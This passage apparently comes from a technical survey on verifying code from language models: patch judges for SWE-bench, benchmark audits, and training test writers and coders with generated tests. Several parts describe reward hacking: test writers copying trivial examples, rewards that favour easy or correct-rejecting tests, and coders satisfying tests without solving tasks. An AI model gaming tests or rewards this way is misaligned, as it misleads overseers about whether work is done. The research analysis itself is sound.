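| Judge | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one patch | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | yes | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | yes | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, model judge | no | 53.2% | 66.2% |
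| SWE-RM | no | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For the stronger coding model, choosing a patch with Agentless tests did worse than submitting a single patch without choosing, while choosing with SWE-RM gained 7.6 points. The comparison did not include combining tests with a model judge, the best method in R2E-Gym, so it is better evidence against relying on generated tests alone than against using them at all.

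SWE-RM also depends on tests, because Shum and colleagues labeled each training attempt as correct or wrong by running tests on its patch. People who use the trained judge don't need to run tests, but its training labels include any false accepts and false rejects from those earlier runs.

### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist for each issue

A single score gives no reason for preferring a patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have a model write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each issue. The model first explores the repository, so that the items can refer to the actual code. The items cover four subjects:

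- whether the edits are small and in the right place
- whether the patch does what the issue asks
- whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening the existing tests
- whether the code is likely to run as intended

Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. A second model then reads the patch and gives each item a mark s of 1 or 0. The patch's score is

S = Σws / Σw.

Suppose the checklist for the SymPy issue had three items: the function finds 0 when a is a multiple of p (weight 3), it still finds the other roots (weight 3), and the patch changes only this function (weight 1). A patch that finds 0 but loses the other roots would score (3 + 1) / 7, or about 0.57. The same patch would pass a reproduction test that checks only for 0.

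Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the checklists and GPT-5 use them to mark 16 patches per task from each of two smaller models. They compared this method with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5's direct judgments of the patches.

| How the method chooses | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
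| GPT-5's direct judgment | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Any of 16 correct | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists did better than tests generated by the same model, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with an older test generator. But the test-based method scored patches only on the new tests, without the regression filter that helped a lot in R2E-Gym.

Some patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist items these patches failed as useful, mostly because they identified a missed cause of the bug or a neglected special case. It classified the rest as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so this isn't an independent check. Even the developers' own fixes lost points when a checklist specified too narrowly where to make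 the edit, so a checklist, like an overly specific test, can reject correct patches.

SWE-RM can't look at the repository while scoring, and the checklist writer explores it before seeing any patch. *Dockerless* (2026) tries to address both limitations with a judge that is given a particular patch and searches the repository before reaching a verdict, again without running the project.

### Tests that agents write while they work

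All of these methods judge finished patches, but coding agents also write tests for their own use while working on a patch. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined this practice in 3,000 attempts, with six models each trying all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models worked through a simple command-line tool whose instructions suggested testing special cases but left the details to the model.

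The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, then how often it created a test file on tasks it solved and on tasks it didn't.

| Model | Tasks solved | Test file, solved tasks | Test file, unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
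| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

Test writing varied far more between models than between solved and unsolved tasks. GPT-5.2 almost never created a test file, yet it solved more tasks than three models that nearly always did. When models wrote tests, they ran them an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.8 times on tasks they solved. A likely reason is that hard tasks lead to more testing.

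Many of these files barely test the code. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions and 20 print statements, and the other models also wrote more print statements than assertions. A print statement doesn't compare a value with an expected one, so these files are closer to the traces used in program repair than to tests.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models and reran all the tasks. They told the two models that wrote the fewest tests to create at least one test file, and two that wrote many to create none.

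| Model | New instruction | Change in solved tasks (of 500) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 0 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | −5 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | −13 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | −9 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 new tasks but failed 27 that it had solved before, so its total stayed at 359. Each task had one run under each instruction, so randomness could explain much of this difference in which tasks it solved.

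The experiment shows that forbidding new test files can save a third to half of the input tokens, with a drop in solved tasks too small to measure reliably on 500 tasks. It doesn't prove that the tests were useless. Both models that stopped writing test files solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The models could also still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it in a file, and neither counts as writing a test in the study.

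These tests also come from the same conversation as the patch, and when models write tests after the code, they often repeat the code's mistakes in the tests. A separate testing agent avoids this problem, so a weak result for an agent's own tests doesn't contradict the gain in R2E-Gym.

### What the benchmark scores are worth now

All of these percentages rely on the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The 59.4% they found faulty, a figure mentioned earlier, divide into three groups, given here as shares of the 138 tasks:

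- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct patch doesn't need. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so most correct patches failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't request. The SymPy task is an example. The developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only the one about the missing 0.
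- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no patch written from the description alone could pass them, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The true share could be higher, since the audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of a developer's fix or an issue's text from memory. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

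These faults do more damage to comparisons of coding models than to comparisons of judges. A judge can change the result only when some patches pass the hidden tests and others fail, so if no patch can pass, every judge fails equally. Memorization is a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix could write checklists or tests that favor patches resembling it. Raghavendra and colleagues hid the project's later history from the model that wrote the checklists, but they couldn't remove what it had learned in training. Memorization could also help explain how GPT-5.2 managed without writing tests, although Claude Opus 4.5 had memorized some answers too and still wrote tests for most tasks.

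OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. An automated check followed by a review with coding agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solves 80.3% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

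Some of those passes may be false accepts, because an incomplete patch can pass tests that check too little. The engineers judged such tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the figure from the agent-assisted review was only 4.1%. This fault makes patches look better than they are, and it may be the harder one to notice.

Some evidence from other benchmarks suggests that a model judge and tests work best together, although it comes from training a coding model rather than choosing its patches. Shum and colleagues trained one model with a reward from tests alone and another with a reward that added SWE-RM's score. The second did better on SWE-bench Verified (54.8% vs. 51.8%), SWE-bench Live (22.4% vs. 20.0%) and SWE-bench Multilingual (35.7% vs. 33.3%). A model trained with SWE-RM's score as the only reward reached 20.4% on Live and 33.0% on Multilingual, about the same as with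 tests alone.

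## Training a model to write tests

Most of the tests so far came from models with no special training in writing them. Training a model to write tests requires deciding what makes a test good. A test should have the correct expected output and expose wrong programs, but these requirements tend to conflict. In the car repair task, the test with one mechanic and one car is easy to get right but exposes almost no wrong programs. The input with four mechanics and ten cars exposes the even-sharing program, but its output is harder to predict.

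Prasad and colleagues measured this conflict on the 170 subtly faulty programs from their repair experiments. A model wrote tests either from the task description alone or after being shown the faulty program and asked to make it fail. The table also includes each model's trained version, called UTGen.

| Model and method | Revealing input | Right output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
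| Qwen2.5 7B, asked for a failure | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, asked for a failure | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

Asking the 7B model for a test that the code would fail raised the share of inputs that reveal a bug by 13.53 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct outputs by 16.47 points. The share of tests with both, which is what matters, hardly changed. The 32B model and GPT-4o each found twice as many revealing inputs without getting fewer outputs right. The conflict between revealing bugs and getting outputs right is therefore strongest in small models, which most of the training experiments use.

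### How UTGen builds its training data

UTGen learns by imitation, so it needs examples of tests that are both right and revealing. Prasad and colleagues made them from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data that includes Python tasks with solutions:

1. The model edits the reference solution so that it contains a fault.
2. The model writes several inputs that might expose the fault. The method runs both programs on each input and keeps the inputs on which their outputs differ. The reference solution's output becomes the expected output.
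3. The model sees the finished test and writes an explanation of why this output is right.

If the task is to add two numbers, step 1 might turn `a + b` into `a * b`. Step 2 discards the inputs 2 and 2 because both programs return 4. It keeps 2 and 3, with 5 as the expected output. In training, the model learns to produce the input, the explanation and the output, in that order, from the description and the faulty program. Once trained, it needs no reference solution.

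The explanations may be a weakness, because a model that already knows the answer can justify it without having a reliable way to find it. The edited programs may also contain different mistakes from the ones models make by accident. Even so, UTGen's tests were better for choosing a program than the same model's ordinary tests. With ten programs from Qwen2.5 7B for each HumanEval+ task, UTGen's tests led to a correct choice on 88.0% of tasks, compared with 85.4% for tests written from the description, a difference of about four tasks.

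### Rewarding correct tests

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example tests, only a rule for scoring the tests a model writes. Several of the methods below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same task, often eight, and each one's reward r becomes

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Only reward differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing if all eight responses earn the same reward.

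The simplest reward is the share of tests that a reference solution passes, but a model can earn it in full by writing only easy tests. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes this problem in the development of a method called UTRL. The reward also counted how many wrong programs the tests exposed, but the model still ended up copying two or three basic examples from the task description, because a short suite of copied examples is nearly always right.

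The solution was to divide the number of correct tests by the number written or by 12, whichever is larger. Three copied examples then score 3/12 instead of 3/3. This stops the model from writing very few tests, but twelve easy ones would still get full marks for correctness.

### Rewarding the exposure of a faulty program

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for exposing a mistake. The model sees a task description and a faulty program, and writes one test. It earns equal rewards for using the requested format, for predicting the same output as the reference solution, and for making the faulty program fail. The last reward requires the expected output to be correct, so the model can't earn it by inventing an output that no program returns. But an easy test with the right format and expected output earns two of the three rewards even if the faulty program passes it, which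 makes it a safe choice.

Changing the mix of rewards did not solve this. Li and colleagues trained versions with three different mixes:

| What the reward counts | Right output | Revealing input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, and revealing inputs whatever the output | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only tests with both | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| All of these | 65.6% | 47.1% | 30.3% |

When the model was rewarded for revealing inputs whether or not the output was correct, it found many more of them but gave fewer correct outputs. The share of tests with both a revealing input and a correct output stayed at about 30%.

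Li and colleagues therefore changed the faulty programs instead. Whenever the test writer exposes one, GPT-4o-mini writes more solutions to the same task, without being told to make mistakes. If one of them passes the test writer's test but fails at least one of the task's human-written tests, it becomes the next faulty program. For example, if the test writer exposes `a * b` with "2 and 3 give 5", the next program could add the numbers but ignore minus signs. It passes the same test, so the test writer has to learn to try a negative number.

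The researchers evaluated the method on 911 faulty programs for competition-style problems. These are the results for 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test writer | Right output | Right and revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| ATGen, fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen, changing faulty programs | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of programs. Replacing the programs that the test writer had exposed added 3 points, while trying to replace every program added only 0.6. The comparison with UTGen is uneven because ATGen, unlike UTGen, was trained on problems from the same sources as the evaluation.

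Training on accidental mistakes also worked better than training on deliberate ones. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for programs with subtle flaws, the test writer scored at most 32.7%, compared with 34.0% with fixed programs. This is some reason to doubt the value of the edited programs in UTGen's training data, although UTGen uses them for imitation.

The two requirements also continued to conflict. When GPT-4o-mini had up to 30 attempts to find a harder program instead of 10, the share of revealing inputs rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the share of correct outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%.

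### Rewarding the advantage of correct programs

ATGen rewards a test for exposing an error in one particular program, but a test used to choose among many programs has to help the correct ones score higher than all the wrong ones. CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), rewards each test for its estimated contribution to d = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b, the expected advantage of a correct program over a wrong one.

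One model writes both the programs and the tests for each task. Trusted tests first sort the programs into correct and wrong. The reward for a generated test then follows two rules:

- If every correct program passes the test, it earns one point for each wrong program that fails it.
- If any correct program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

Here are the rewards for some tests of the sum of two numbers, when the model has written two correct programs and two wrong ones:

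| Test | Correct programs | `a * b` | `a - b` | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 → 5 | pass | fail | fail | +2 |
| 2, 2 → 4 | pass | pass | fail | +1 |
| 0, 0 → 0 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| 2, 3 → 7 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| 3, 4 → 12 | fail | pass | fail | −1 |
| −2, 2 → −4 | fail | pass | pass | −2 |

The test with two zeros is always right, so a reward for correctness would give it the full amount. CURE gives it no reward because it doesn't help choose a program. The test that expects 7 also gets no reward. It is wrong, but every program fails it, so it doesn't affect which program is chosen.

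A reward of zero can still encourage easy tests because CURE, like GRPO, compares each reward with the others in its group. Suppose a group contains one trivial test that earns 0 and three toxic tests that each earn −2. The average is −1.5, so the trivial test is well above it, and training makes such tests more likely. CURE may therefore push a model toward easy inputs on hard tasks, where the model's more demanding tests often have wrong outputs.

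The reward also depends on the trusted tests being thorough. If they accept a wrong program, CURE counts that program as correct, and a generated test that exposes it cannot earn a positive reward. And the model has to write both correct and wrong programs for a task. If none is correct, there is no program to check the tests' expected outputs against, and if none is wrong, every test earns zero.

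Wang and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on 4,500 problems. After training, using 16 generated tests to choose one of 16 programs was 9.0% more accurate, and the accuracy of single programs rose by 5.3%. The same trained model wrote both the programs and the tests, so better tests explain only part of the 9.0% gain.

### Training the test writer against a coder

UTRL trains two models in turn, a test writer and a coder. For each task, the test writer produces a whole test suite and the coder writes eight programs. UTRL drops every test that the reference solution fails, then computes the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. This share counts for 85% of the test writer's reward, and the adjusted share of correct tests counts for the other 15%.

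Suppose a suite has five tests, three of which are correct, and those three expose six of the eight programs. The reward is 0.85 × 6/8 + 0.15 × 3/12, or about 0.68.

Once the test writer stops improving, the coder trains to pass its tests. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the share of the coder's programs in which the tests found mistakes from 0.626 to 0.375, because the coder made fewer or subtler mistakes. Training the test writer further raised the share to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement.

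Lee and colleagues used the tests to choose one of 32 programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for each of 945 competition problems. Without this selection, submitting one program per problem solved about 8% of the problems.

| Source of the tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating its own best suites | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating official tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
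| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% |
| Official tests | 20.3% |

The version in the second row also started from Qwen3-4B and used the same measure of exposed programs. It wrote eight test suites per task and learned to imitate the one that exposed the most programs. Reinforcement learning used the same information much more effectively.

The researchers also varied the weight of exposure in the reward, training each version for 50 steps:

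| Weight of exposure | Right tests | Solved, Qwen3-4B programs | Solved, Qwen3-8B programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

The mixed reward worked best, but rewarding only correctness, with the adjustment for short suites, came within about a point of it. The untrained model's tests solved 9.8% in both cases, so most of the gain after 50 steps didn't require any reward for exposing wrong programs.

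Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same base model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 4,500 training tasks for both. When the tests were used to choose among programs by Qwen3-8B, the chosen programs solved 14.1% of the competition problems with UTRL and 9.7% with CURE. On LiveCodeBench, they solved 52.4% with UTRL and 47.7% with CURE. This is the most closely matched comparison between two of these methods, but the test budgets differed. CURE supplied 16 tests written separately, while UTRL supplied one suite written as a whole, with a reward that encouraged at least 12 tests.

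Lee and colleagues trained the UTRL model in this comparison for only one round, against the original coder, so its lead can't come from competition with an improving coder. The lead may come from planning a suite as a whole, since tests written separately often repeat each other, or from using reference solutions, whereas CURE used only trusted tests.

UTRL's reward has its own loophole, because it treats every program that differs from the reference as wrong. In the exercise about printing which of two different numbers is larger, a test could pair the forbidden input 7 and 7 with the reference's output. That test would count as right and earn a reward for rejecting correct programs that handle equal numbers differently. An input validator would close this loophole if it contained all the task's rules.

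Other methods change what the reward measures. *CVeDRL* (2026) combines test accuracy with line coverage, which is a weak guide to whether a test exposes mistakes. In *ACE* (2026), the model writes only inputs, and the method uses what happens when programs run on them. The model doesn't have to predict outputs, but if two programs return different answers, the input alone can't determine which is right.

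### Are the inputs harder or the predictions worse?

Liang and colleagues studied the conflict in the most detail. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 506 competition problems from TC-Bench and found that test correctness improved much more than the effective kill rate. The model wrote five tests per problem from the description alone, without reasoning first. Each problem came with 5 to 8 reference programs and 5 to 19 wrong ones.

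The main terms of the reward were

0.25C + 0.25K + 0.25O + 0.15V,

where C is the share of tests that are fully correct, K the effective kill rate, O the potential kill rate, and V the share of inputs on which the reference programs run and agree. Smaller terms covered the format, the number of tests and excessive length.

The potential kill rate is there to reward near misses. Without it, a revealing input with a wrong expected output earns no more for exposing programs than an input that could expose none. To find out what each kill reward contributed, Liang and colleagues removed first O and then both O and K. They trained every version three times from different random starting points. These are the averages on 142 other problems:

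| Version | Correct tests | Potential kill rate | Effective kill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| No kill rewards, 50 steps | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| Effective kills only, 50 steps | 45.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| Both kill rewards, 50 steps | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| Both kill rewards, 75 steps | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

The model trained without kill rewards wrote the most correct tests, but it had moved to easier inputs, which could expose fewer wrong programs than the untrained model's inputs. This happened in all three runs. Its effective kill rate was still slightly higher than that of any other version.

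The differences in the last column are too small to rank the trained versions. After 50 steps, the three runs with both kill rewards had effective kill rates between 11.9% and 14.8%, and the three without them had rates between 13.6% and 15.1%. The kill rewards therefore didn't measurably increase the number of wrong programs that correct tests exposed, but the experiment doesn't prove that they do harm.

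The reason is that the expected outputs were often wrong. The version with both chose inputs that could expose wrong programs in 254 more cases than the version without kill rewards, but it gave the correct output in only 32% of those additional cases.

Those wrong outputs have two possible explanations. The kill rewards may have led the model to choose inputs whose outputs are harder to predict, or training on those rewards may have made the model worse at predicting outputs in general. A model's score on its own tests can't distinguish between the two, because each version of the model predicts outputs for different inputs.

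Liang and colleagues separated them by having every version answer the same questions. On 64 of the training problems, each of the three 50-step versions wrote its usual tests. The researchers threw away the expected outputs and kept the inputs. Then each version predicted the outputs for its own inputs and for the other two versions' inputs. The table gives the share of predictions that were right, averaged over three runs:

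| Version that chose the inputs | Predicted by no-kill version | Predicted by effective-kill version | Predicted by both-kill version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kill rewards | 62.7% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| Effective kills only | 59.6% | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Both kill rewards | 56.2% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

Each column shows one predictor's accuracy on different sets of inputs. All three predictors did worse on the effective-kill version's inputs than on the no-kill version's, by an average of 3.8 points. The predictors can be compared on the same inputs within each row. On inputs that both versions had answered, the effective-kill version was 1.2 points more accurate than the no-kill version. Its lower accuracy on its own tests therefore came from harder inputs, not from worse prediction.

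Adding the reward for potential kills had a less favorable effect. On these 64 problems, the inputs became another 2.9 points harder to answer but exposed no more wrong programs, and predictions on identical inputs became 0.8 points worse.

The training was short and covered only about 60% of the training problems, even after 75 steps. Liang and colleagues had used the 142 evaluation problems in earlier work and chose 75 steps partly from one run's results on them, so the final figures may be slightly too good. In another run, the model sometimes wrote such a long fifth input that its response ended before the test was complete, which lost it all five tests on nine problems.

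Using a larger model helped more than this training. Without training for the task, Qwen3.6-27B reached an effective kill rate of 18.3%. A model that an outside service offered as GPT-5.6 Sol got 76.2% of its tests right and had a potential kill rate of 40.2% and an effective kill rate of 38.6%. It gave the right output for 23 of its 24 most revealing inputs. Liang and colleagues could not verify which model the service was running, and it may have reasoned before answering, which the 9B model did not do. But if this result is typical of strong models, they now miss kills on these problems mainly because they never try the right input, not because they predict the wrong output.

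### Whether training can do without trusted material

Every method so far gets its information about right and wrong from somewhere outside the model:

| Method | Trusted material | Source of the wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| UTGen | reference solutions | the model's edits to the reference |
| ATGen | reference solutions and human-written tests | GPT-4o-mini's attempts |
| CURE | human-written or other trusted tests | the model's own attempts |
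| UTRL | reference solutions | the coder's attempts |
| Liang and colleagues | several reference programs per task | a fixed collection |

*ACE* also uses trusted tests. Wang and colleagues accurately describe CURE as training without "ground-truth code", but the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still uses reference supervision. The trusted tests provide the supervision that reference solutions provide in other methods.

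None of these experiments shows a test writer improving through training without trusted tests or reference solutions. Once trained, though, a test writer can work without them. UTRL trained its test writer on one collection of competition problems, then used it to write tests for LiveCodeBench from the task descriptions alone. With programs by Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks solved rose from 55.4% using the test writer's tests from before training to 59.3% using its tests from after. Someone with old tasks and known answers can therefore train a test writer for similar new tasks.

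Agreement among the model's own programs and tests is the obvious substitute for trusted material. ConVerTest already uses agreement to filter tests without a reference solution, and a similar rule could supply a reward. Sol-Ver, a 2025 method in which a program writer and a test writer improve through self-play, may be a step in this direction. But agreement can come from a shared misunderstanding. If most of a model's programs multiply when they should add, a reward based on agreement would treat multiplication as correct. Under CURE's rules, the test "2 and 3 give 6" would then earn a point for every program that adds, and training would make the model more likely to write tests like it.

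## Using generated tests as the reward for a coding model

Tests written by a model can also provide the reward for training the model that writes the programs. A wrong test can do more damage here than when choosing among candidates, because it can affect every program the model writes afterwards rather than just one submission.

### From tests to an update

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect programming tasks.
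2. Have a model write tests for each task.
3. Run a reference solution, or a strong model's program, on the tests. Drop the tests it fails, and drop tasks with too few tests left.
4. Have the coding model write several programs for a task, often eight.
5. Run each program on the task's tests and turn the passes into a reward.
6. Update the model so that programs with above-average rewards for their group become more likely, then return to step 4 with another task.

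The first three steps usually happen once, while the last three repeat for hundreds or thousands of updates. A mistake that survives the filter therefore affects the reward every time the task comes up. (Methods such as CURE and UTRL, which train the tester along with the coder, also repeat step 2.)

### Rewarding a full pass or a share of passes

The reward in step 5 can be all or nothing, with 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests passed. Suppose the car repair task has ten correct tests and the model writes four programs. The table gives each reward and the A that GRPO computes from it, where a positive A makes a program more likely:

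| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | A | Share | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.02 |
| Crashes if there is one mechanic | 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.76 |
| Shares cars evenly | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Always crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.52 |

Rewarding the share of tests passed raises the probability of the second program almost as much as that of the correct one, although the second program is wrong. An all-or-nothing reward lowers its probability but gives it the same reward as a program that always crashes. If the model had not written the correct program, the all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for every program, and the model would learn nothing from the task. Rewarding the share would still make the nearly correct program more likely.

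A wrong test does more harm when the reward is all or nothing than when it is the share of tests passed. If one of ten expected outputs is wrong, a correct program passes nine tests, so it gets no reward under all-or-nothing scoring but loses only a tenth of its reward when scored by the share passed.

### AceCoder

In early 2025, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues built a set of training tasks for *ACECODER* with tests written entirely by models. They started with about 124,000 Python questions from three public collections. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in the style of a LeetCode problem and wrote about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per question and discarded every test that program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. The final set had 87,149 questions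 with an average of about 16 tests each.

The filter uses a single model-written program as the reference solution. As Zeng and colleagues argue, filtering makes the remaining tests consistent with each other. But the tests can all share that program's mistake, as with ConVerTest's filter.

The researchers used the tests in two ways. The first was to train a *reward model*, which reads a question and a program and returns a score without running the program. They sampled 16 programs per question and formed pairs of a better and a worse program. The better one had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the worse one by more than 40 percentage points. The worse one had to pass at least one test, because a program that passes none may only have a small syntax error or lack a package. This gave about 307,000 pairs. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two programs, the reward model treats the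 probability that the first is better as

1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

and training raises this probability for the better program in each pair.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 programs raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over several benchmarks from 40.9% to 49.3%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's from 55.2% to 57.8%. Filtering the tests accounted for part of the gain. With 16 programs to choose from, the averages were 45.2% for Llama and 56.6% for Qwen when the reward model was trained on unfiltered tests, and 47.7% and 57.6% when it was trained on filtered tests.

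The second use was as a direct reward, all or nothing, in reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model with the reward model's score. These are the averages over the same benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Tests as reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 52.3% | 49.1% |
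| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% |

The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained the most. Its HumanEval+ score rose from 53.0% to 78.0% in 80 training steps. But the instruct version of the same model started at 86.0% and fell to 84.8% after the same kind of training. The base model's score on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, barely changed, going from 28.7% to 28.5%. Much of the 25-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

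Models can learn to satisfy tests or other rewards without solving the task. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this is why the reward model gave weaker results with the base model.

### Building suites from accepted programs

Contest problems offer a better filter than one model-written program, because many come with human submissions that the contest site has accepted. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used such submissions to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems. GPT-4o wrote some small test inputs directly, but most inputs came from generators it wrote. For a problem with yes-or-no answers, it wrote a generator for each answer, since random inputs might all give "no". It also described several flawed programs and wrote generators for inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly.

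A validator, also written by GPT-4o, removed inputs that broke the rules. Up to eight accepted programs then supplied the outputs. If two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, the researchers kept the inputs and outputs on which they agreed. About a quarter of the problems needed a special function to compare outputs, for example because the order of a list didn't matter. The whole process cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

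To measure the remaining errors, He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with those of official tests or the contest site. *Precision* is the share of passing programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that pass. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over four difficulty levels. TACO and CodeContests are older collections.

| Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o |
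|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61% / 79% | 88% / 75% |
| CodeContests | 52% / 86% | 85% / 89% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42% / 92% | 81% / 98% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79% / 92% | 93% / 96% |

Most of the improvement in precision came from the generators. When a weak model attempts hard problems, many of the programs that pass the tests are still wrong. At the highest difficulty, 44% of the Qwen programs that passed HardTests were wrong, compared with 82% of those that passed TACO's tests.

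He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTests. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with HardTests. The two trained models' pass@1 scores differ by only two or three problems, so the pass@10 result is stronger evidence that better tests helped.

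Accepted submissions are available for only some tens of thousands of problems. KodCode, a 2025 collection of 447,000 problems, avoids this limit by having models write the questions, solutions and tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on KodCode and on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. The DeepCoder version averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks and the KodCode version 33.5%, even though the KodCode run used nearly twice as much data. The two sets also have different questions, so the tests may explain only part of the gap.

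False rejects, where tests fail correct code, are a major problem for real repositories. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set of repository issues. Models from two families looked for correct fixes that the tests rejected, and the audit counted a fix only if running the tests confirmed the rejection. They found such a fix for 1,091 tasks (48%), and both families agreed on 963 of them. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the task description without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the audit's checks.

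### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

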